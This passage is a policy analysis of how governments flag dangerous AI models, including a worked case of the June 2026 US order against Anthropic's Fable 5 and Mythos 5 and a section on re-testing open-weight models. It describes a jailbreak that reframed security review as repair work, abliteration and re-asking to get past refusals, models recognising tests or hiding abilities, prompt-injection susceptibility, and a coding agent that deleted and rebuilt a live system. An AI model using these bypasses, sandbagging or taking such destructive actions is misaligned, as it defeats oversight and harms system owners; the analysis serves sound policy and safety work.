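No American designation has become public. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, confirmed that the agency was talking to frontier developers but named none of them. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The NSA may well have designated models already, since the order does not require it to announce its decisions.

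The European position is also unclear, which is harder to excuse because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. By early December 2026, there had been no credible report of the list or of any designation under Article 52(4). The article sets no deadline for the first list and lets the Commission protect trade secrets, but a list containing only names would reveal very little confidential information.

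The category may contain models even if the European Commission has designated none. The Commission confirms that since August 2025, providers have had to notify it of their most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that several dozen models have passed the compute threshold, and each of these belongs on the list unless its provider has successfully contested the classification.

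### How often a flag would be right

Any test will sometimes pass a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. Suppose that officials test 50 models, of which 5 are truly past the threshold. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average it finds 4 dangerous models, misses 1, and raises 4.5 false alarms among the other 45. The share of flags that are right is:

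4 ÷ (4 + 4.5) = 47%

A flag from a fairly good test is more likely to be wrong than right, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one and even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces many false alarms.

Officials can change the balance by adding a second test or moving the threshold. The table's figures for a second test hold if it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's. The figures in the last two rows hold if the scores of dangerous and harmless models form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The stricter threshold wrongly flags 2% of harmless models and catches 53% of dangerous ones, while the looser threshold flags 25% and catches 93%.

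| Rule | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 47% |
| Flag if both of two tests are positive | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 88% |
| Flag if either of two tests is positive | 4.8 | 0.2 | 8.55 | 36% |
| One test, stricter threshold | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 75% |
| One test, looser threshold | 4.6 | 0.4 | 11.25 | 29% |

Adding a second test works better than changing the threshold, whether officials want fewer false alarms or fewer missed models. Requiring two positive results finds more dangerous models than the stricter threshold and raises half as many false alarms. Accepting either positive result misses fewer dangerous models than the looser threshold and also raises fewer false alarms. A second test can reduce both errors because it adds information, while moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. Requiring two positive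 results doesn't double the amount of testing, because officials only have to retest the eight or nine models that the first test flagged.

A second test helps less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. A model that recognises one simulated network as a test will probably recognise another, and a tester who gives a model too few tokens the first time may do so again. The second test should use a different method. For example, after a simulated attack, officials could have the model search for unknown flaws in real software, or retrain it briefly in case it is hiding an ability.

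The results also depend heavily on how common dangerous models are. If 25 of the 50 models were past the threshold, the same single test would find 20, miss 5 and raise 2.5 false alarms, and 89% of its flags would be right. Something similar is happening with cyber ability, because several developers have released models comparable to Mythos Preview since April. This makes flags more reliable but less useful, because they no longer pick out the few models that need urgent attention.

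All these rates are invented. To measure the real ones, officials would need models whose true abilities they already knew, and they have few or no such models for the most dangerous abilities. Any estimate the NSA has made would presumably be classified along with its benchmark.

### What each error costs

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to flag a harmless one. Compared with one test, the "either" rule avoids 0.8 misses and adds 4.05 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm (4.05 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 5.1). The "both" rule has the opposite effect, so it is better if a miss is less bad than that. One test alone is never the best choice, leaving aside the price of the second test.

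If a government misses a model that has crossed the line, criminals may be able to use it before defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. The damage is greatest for the first model with a new ability. Missing the tenth model that can take over a corporate network matters less, because attackers can already use the other nine and defenders have had some warning. Missing a model is also worse if the developer then releases its weights.

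The harm from a false alarm depends on what the government does next. Under the American order as written, a wrongly flagged model is delayed by at most the 30 days of government access, and only if its developer takes part. In practice the consequences can be larger. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models under export controls and a limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that lasted about two weeks. These were not necessarily false alarms, but they show how disruptive one would be. Hospitals, banks and universities that had built services on Anthropic's models found that a government decision could cut them off without warning. Defenders also lose a model that could have found flaws for them.

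In Europe a wrongly designated model can stay on sale, so its customers lose little. Its provider has to assess risks, report serious incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity for at least six months before it can ask for a reassessment. A large developer already does most of this, but the work could be a major expense for a small company with one specialised model.

The rule for deciding that a model has crossed the line should depend on what that decision leads to. A flag that leads only to more testing can be wrong most of the time and still be worthwhile. An order to withdraw a model from customers needs much better evidence, such as positive results from two different kinds of test.

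### Secret or public thresholds

The main argument for classifying the benchmark, given in Tech Policy Press, is that adversaries could learn from a published one what the government can detect. A list of test tasks might also include flaws that nobody has fixed.

These arguments justify hiding the tasks much more clearly than hiding the threshold. If the NSA announced that it would designate any model able to take over a well-defended corporate network in half of its attempts, an adversary would learn little, since UK AISI already publishes results of this kind. A developer could try to stay just below the threshold by making its model worse at hacking, which would do no harm if the model really were worse. The developer could also make the model only look worse, but secret tasks and careful elicitation guard against that whether or not the threshold is public.

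For decades, American officials have published measurable limits for export controls, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while keeping their methods of assessment secret. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips likewise gives companies an exact figure. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI. Developers would know from a public screen, based on computing power or ability, whether to expect a review before a training run ends. The review itself would use classified tests.

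Secrecy also makes mistakes and favouritism harder to detect. Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the industry, like the public, did not know the thresholds or which models they covered. Outsiders might have been able to compare the NSA's decisions with CAISI's evaluations, but Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's without telling anyone. The case is hypothetical, and it comes from a liberal think tank that firmly opposes this administration. But the worry applies to any president, and under the present rules outsiders could not show that it was unfounded.

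De Mooy would give developers a written decision with the evidence and reasoning, redacted only where national security requires it, and let them appeal to another government authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. None of this would reveal a test task. The Center for American Progress also wants to let courts review restrictions on a model and let Congress overturn them. A court case could easily outlast a 30-day review, so an appeal to an official with a security clearance who can answer within days would probably help developers more.

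### Outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise is positioned to catch errors. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, the director's decisions would reflect that gap and the agency would see no sign of it. The objection is somewhat weaker if the order leaves decisions on individual models to someone else, but the same agencies would still be checking their own work.

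The NSA also has some reason to set a low threshold if it wants to use the models itself. Once the agency decides that a model is covered, the framework invites the developer to give the government early access to it. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba told an intelligence conference in August. There is no evidence that this interest has influenced any designation.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on developers' money. Their staff have security clearances and experience with AI and cyberattack. Government officials would still make the final decision,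 as they do in FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use after an outside assessment. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

This would be clearly better at finding technical mistakes. It would do less to counter pressure from above, because the centres Liu names depend for much of their work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor that concluded the NSA had set the threshold wrongly would be criticising a customer, in a classified report. Sending a copy to the congressional intelligence committees would make the report harder to ignore.

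*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside checks on the developers instead, by auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information. It argues that publication alone can't settle whether a developer's safety claims are true, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. The same reasoning supports outside assessors for a classified benchmark. The EU's scientific panel partly fills this role, since its members don't take instructions from anyone and can alert the Commission to a model it has overlooked. But the panel can't overrule a Commission decision not to act.

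### Graded alert levels

Both governments divide advanced models into those past the threshold and those below it, which forces officials to treat a borderline result like a certain one. A scale with several levels would let them respond in proportion to the evidence. The two tests in the example above already provide three levels:

| Result | Models, of 50 | Share truly past the threshold | Possible response |
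|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 3.65 | 88% | Limit release while defenders fix flaws |
| One test positive | 9.7 | 16% | Test further and warn defenders privately |
| Neither test positive | 36.65 | 0.5% | Release as planned |

The middle level is the useful one because it lets officials spend their remaining time and money on the models they are least sure about. Under a yes-or-no rule, they would have to either restrict all ten or so of these models, most of them harmless, or release them all, including one or two dangerous ones.

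De Mooy's proposal sets out categories of government response rather than levels of danger. A review would end in one of five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Officials would have to justify their decision in writing, and if they ran out of time, the developer could release the model. That default protects developers from endless reviews, but it also allows a model to be released when testing is unfinished, just as if the tests had found no problem. Officials would need to reserve enough of the review period for the long test runs that the most capable models require.

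Developers already use scales of this kind. Axios reported that OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI released it anyway. The public knows how OpenAI graded its own model but not whether the NSA designated it. A government scale could apply similar levels to every company's models, so that officials and customers could compare them.

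More levels also require more precise tests. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, a range that could span three levels of a five-level scale. Developers would dispute each boundary, and officials under pressure might choose a middle level to avoid a decision. Current cyber tests can probably support no more than three levels, and for biological weapons, even a test that reliably separated dangerous models from others would be an improvement.

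## A worked case: the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. Officials already knew the model could hack, because Anthropic had said in April that its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could. But a report that users could get past the model's safeguards alarmed them. They had about a day to judge how serious this was and no agreed standard for doing so.

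### From release to shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had the hacking safeguards removed and went only to the vetted partners in Project Glasswing.

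Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

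Accounts of what happened on June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act and that the administration then reluctantly imposed controls.

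A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

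### What the jailbreak made possible

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She describes the researchers' tests in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. They gave the models open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. It cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work, and after several manual steps they had scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

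Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The researchers had therefore bypassed a safeguard, but they got only what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Moussouris, who had read the report, also thought it showed only normal defensive work.

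Test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models make the conclusion more plausible. The results come from Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and from two earlier models.

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Write a working exploit for a Firefox flaw | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws, but ten times as likely to write a working Firefox exploit. A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to find known flaws therefore gives an attacker little that Opus 4.8 would not. It would have been a real emergency if the jailbreak had let people write Firefox exploits, because the safeguards were meant to contain that ability.

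### What governments had tested before release

UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5, and Anthropic published the institute's conclusions on release day. The model took over The Last Ones, the institute's simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, as often as the later version of Mythos Preview had. It did not finish a newer simulation, Doing Life, which adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had got past step 21 of 23 in that simulation. Overall, the institute found that Mythos 5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview.

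The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had also spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's launch announcement disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. That disclosure arguably gave officials better grounds for concern about the safeguards than Amazon's report did.

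Anthropic did not say which US agencies took part in this testing, how long they spent or what they found. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody objected. But in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. In a fuller account the next day, Axios reported that those talks took place on June 12, three days after the launch.

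### A private letter with worldwide reach

Lawyers suspected from the start that Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, and Bloomberg confirmed it by publishing the text on June 16. The Commerce Department uses such a letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains.

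Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

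The law firm Mayer Brown identifies several ways in which the order broke new ground, in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- The department had never before applied export controls to a model as a whole, as distinct from its weights or source code.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.
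- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person in the world.

The department's best argument probably rests on deemed exports. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country. The argument requires treating a customer who gets an answer from the model as having received the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch, since the customer never sees the weights or the code. The department could reply that a foreign company could use the answers for distillation. But the regulations exclude compiled software from deemed exports even though an expert can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it, and the same reasoning should probably exclude access to a model.

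Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the legal questions.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington on June 14, but the talks had stalled by June 16. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies among the recipients. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's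 Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

So the more dangerous version returned first. This makes sense if officials trusted the listed organisations more than any safeguard, but it left ordinary customers and Glasswing partners abroad without access. The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days offline.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the rate as 99.9%, and the difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. If 1% of attempts get through and each is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). If only 0.1% get through, the chance is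 about 10%. Anthropic keeps customers' traffic for 30 days, so it might notice someone trying this often. But both figures cover only a technique that Anthropic already knew about, and a new jailbreak could succeed much more often.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from the test. If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had just treated as a threat to national security. The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful because it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

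Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

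It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. SecurityBrief UK reports that the four scores are added to give an initial rating, from "informational" to "critical". Adding them seems a poor method, because an easy, well-known trick could get points on the last two measures even if it gave attackers nothing new.

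### The request to OpenAI

On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown officials the models beforehand, had told them who the partners were, and was limiting the launch at their request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the partners were around 20 organisations, all with government approval. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays a report that the request followed concerns from two White House offices, and that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments could use the models.

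This sequence was better than Anthropic's because officials raised their concerns before the general release, so no customer lost a service. OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but it agreed while its main competitor's best models were under a government order. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said companies now knew that there were "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route, according to S&P Global (2026).

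### Was the order justified?

The administration had a serious reason to worry, because Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if people could easily remove those safeguards, the risk could be large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology. Officials told Axios that they wanted time to strengthen the government's own systems, which might take a few weeks. A source familiar with their thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated.

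Anthropic replied that requiring every developer to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is true if the standard is that nobody can ever bypass a safeguard, because UK AISI has bypassed those of every system it has tested. Press accounts suggest that officials did ask for safeguards that users could not bypass. But one official told Axios that only models at the level of Mythos or above needed to go through the administration. Under that rule, developers could still have released weaker models, but not the most capable ones. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so under a clear and fair law.

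Security professionals objected that the order took tools away from defenders. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that dozens had signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. They noted that OpenAI's similar tool for finding and fixing flaws was not under controls. Most had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about what defenders lost than about the jailbreak. Moussouris argued that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs. In July, after Fable 5 returned, Moussouris still complained that oversensitive safeguards were hindering defenders.

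Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether the order reflected objective security concerns "or something else". Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

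A Washington Post report suggests another explanation. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organisations that it planned to add to Project Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. Anthropic ended the company's access when asked, but Herrera and Nolan relay the Post's claim that the NSA was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. SK Telecom, which other outlets named as the company, denied having ties to China. Gizmodo adds that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman, so the newspaper's account of events that embarrassed Amazon deserves some caution.

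A dispute over who was on the list would explain why the order included Mythos 5. The jailbreak does not explain this, because Glasswing partners already had that model without its hacking safeguards and didn't need a jailbreak. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the whole reason, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request. Hostility may still have made officials less willing to give Anthropic time.

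### Which step failed

Officials knew when the model was coming, UK AISI had measured its abilities, and American testers had worked on its safeguards. The weak step was interpreting new evidence from Amazon's researchers, who had shown that Fable 5 would do something its safeguards were supposed to block. To learn whether this was dangerous, someone had to test whether older models could do the same tasks. That comparison took little work, and Anthropic already had a version of it on the day of the order.

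It is not publicly known whether the government made the same comparison before it acted. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He did not say that CAISI had examined Amazon's report before the letter went out. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their approval.

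Another weakness was how the warning reached the government. It got to the Treasury because the head of one of the world's largest companies happened to be on the phone to the White House. A researcher at a small security firm who had found a much worse jailbreak might have waited days for an answer. Amazon's warning also came without a severity rating, so officials had to judge for themselves whether it was urgent.

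Acting quickly was defensible, because a jailbreak that had unlocked the model's best hacking skills could have done great damage within days. The government could have asked for a pause of two or three days while CAISI ran the comparison, and a company that refused would have had a much weaker case. It is harder to justify keeping Fable 5 offline for 19 days over a technique that gave the same results on models anyone could still use.

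## Re-checking released, open-weight and foreign models

Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Amazon's researchers found a new way past them within two days. A test result describes a model with the particular tools, safeguards and spending limits used in the test. All of these can change after release, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change the model itself.

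### How a harmless model can become dangerous

Even the wording of the instructions can affect a model's scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that the company supplies. The prompt only tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score.

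Better tools can help much more on long tasks than on short ones. If a tool raises a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95%, the model becomes more than five times as likely to get through a 32-step attack without a mistake. Extra computing also helps. In UK AISI's hacking tests, raising the token limit made the tasks that the best models could reliably complete about seven times as long.

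Further training changes the model itself. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and a further-trained version, R1-0528, in May. CAISI (2025) reports that the score on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, rose from 16.7% to 35.5%, and the score on a set of real software repairs rose from 25.4% to 44.6%. The score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, rose only from 87.5% to 89.0%, so an official who re-tested only the model's knowledge would have missed most of the change. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the model further, though few outsiders could match DeepSeek's training.

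People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which edits the parameters so that the model stops refusing. Often they don't need to. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during 10 tasks that involved building exploits step by step. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, UK AISI's testers just asked again.

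Finally, someone may think of a new use for a model. Browser makers publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, launched in August, turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A model in a new setting can also cause trouble when nobody intends harm. Bollinger and colleagues describe how an Amazon Web Services coding agent, given a routine bug to fix in December 2025, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

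### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The centre can download open weights and run them on its own cloud servers, so it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. It has published at least five of these evaluations, the latest jointly with UK AISI.

| Published | Chinese models | American models compared | Main result |
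|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40% on Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model in hacking |
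| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The most cyber-capable American models | Took full control in none of 41 exploit tasks, against an average of 20 |

The first evaluation also tested security. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their tasks. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

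To turn scores into months, CAISI uses a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and fits them to the results with this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The eight-month figure comes from V4 Pro performing about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

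Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, produced the most worrying result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, though the true success rate per attempt could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

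CAISI's comparison conflicts with DeepSeek's own figures, which put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models that were only about two months old. CAISI replies that it chose its tests before seeing any results and that some of them are not public. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions (90% against 91%), but scored well below it on CAISI's private programming test (44% against 60%). These scores support CAISI's case and would fit a model tuned to public questions, though outsiders can't check whether the private test is fair.

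In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI compared safeguards by testing the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models with no added filters, as a user would run them at home. This fairly reflects what users of each model encounter, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model more carefully.

There are also political reasons to be suspicious of CAISI's findings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, used the first evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Later results did not all support his claims, though. In 2025 CAISI found an American model that cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven tests. UK AISI's separate tests gave V4 Pro somewhat better results,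 placing it five months behind on short hacking tasks but more than seven on The Last Ones.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. When Kimi's weights came out on November 4, the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate depends partly on when the analyst makes it.

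Epoch AI's estimate for hacking is about twice as long. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported in October that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking.

Most of the difference probably comes from what each estimate measures. Epoch AI's general index showed an average gap of four months in May (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*), which is much closer to Raschka's figure than to Epoch AI's figure for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after the October estimate and may also have narrowed the gap in hacking.

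The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. All these estimates start from the date a closed model became available, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For a government worried about cyberattacks, this estimate and Epoch AI's cyber estimate are better guides than a general index.

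### Using closed models as a forecast

With these estimates, a government can use a closed model's test result to roughly forecast when anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability. UK AISI calls the interval before then "preparation time" for defenders. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, solved the institute's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run.

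| Gap assumed | Estimate it comes from | When an open-weight model might match it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Raschka, general ability | Early December 2026 |
| 4–7 months | AISI, hacking | January to April 2027 |
| 6–7 months | Lee and Barry, hacking | March to April 2027 |
| 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | May to July 2027 |

The estimates for hacking suggest a date between January and April. When UK AISI published the Zero Energy result on December 1, almost three months of that preparation time had already passed, so officials who count from the date of a test report will overestimate how long they have to prepare. Britain's cyber defence agency, the NCSC, responded to the result the same day by advising organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

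One past case suggests that such forecasts are useful. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed it in July, with its weights due out by July 27, less than four months after the announcement. Kimi K3 was much less consistent, so open-weight models may first succeed when forecast but take longer to become reliable. AISI warns that the past gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

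Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western cyber agencies that such abilities can no longer be limited to people with good intentions. This is right about the long run, but a delay of several months is more valuable than Uren suggests, because software makers who already have the better model can repair a great many flaws in that time.

### What attacks add, and why they come late

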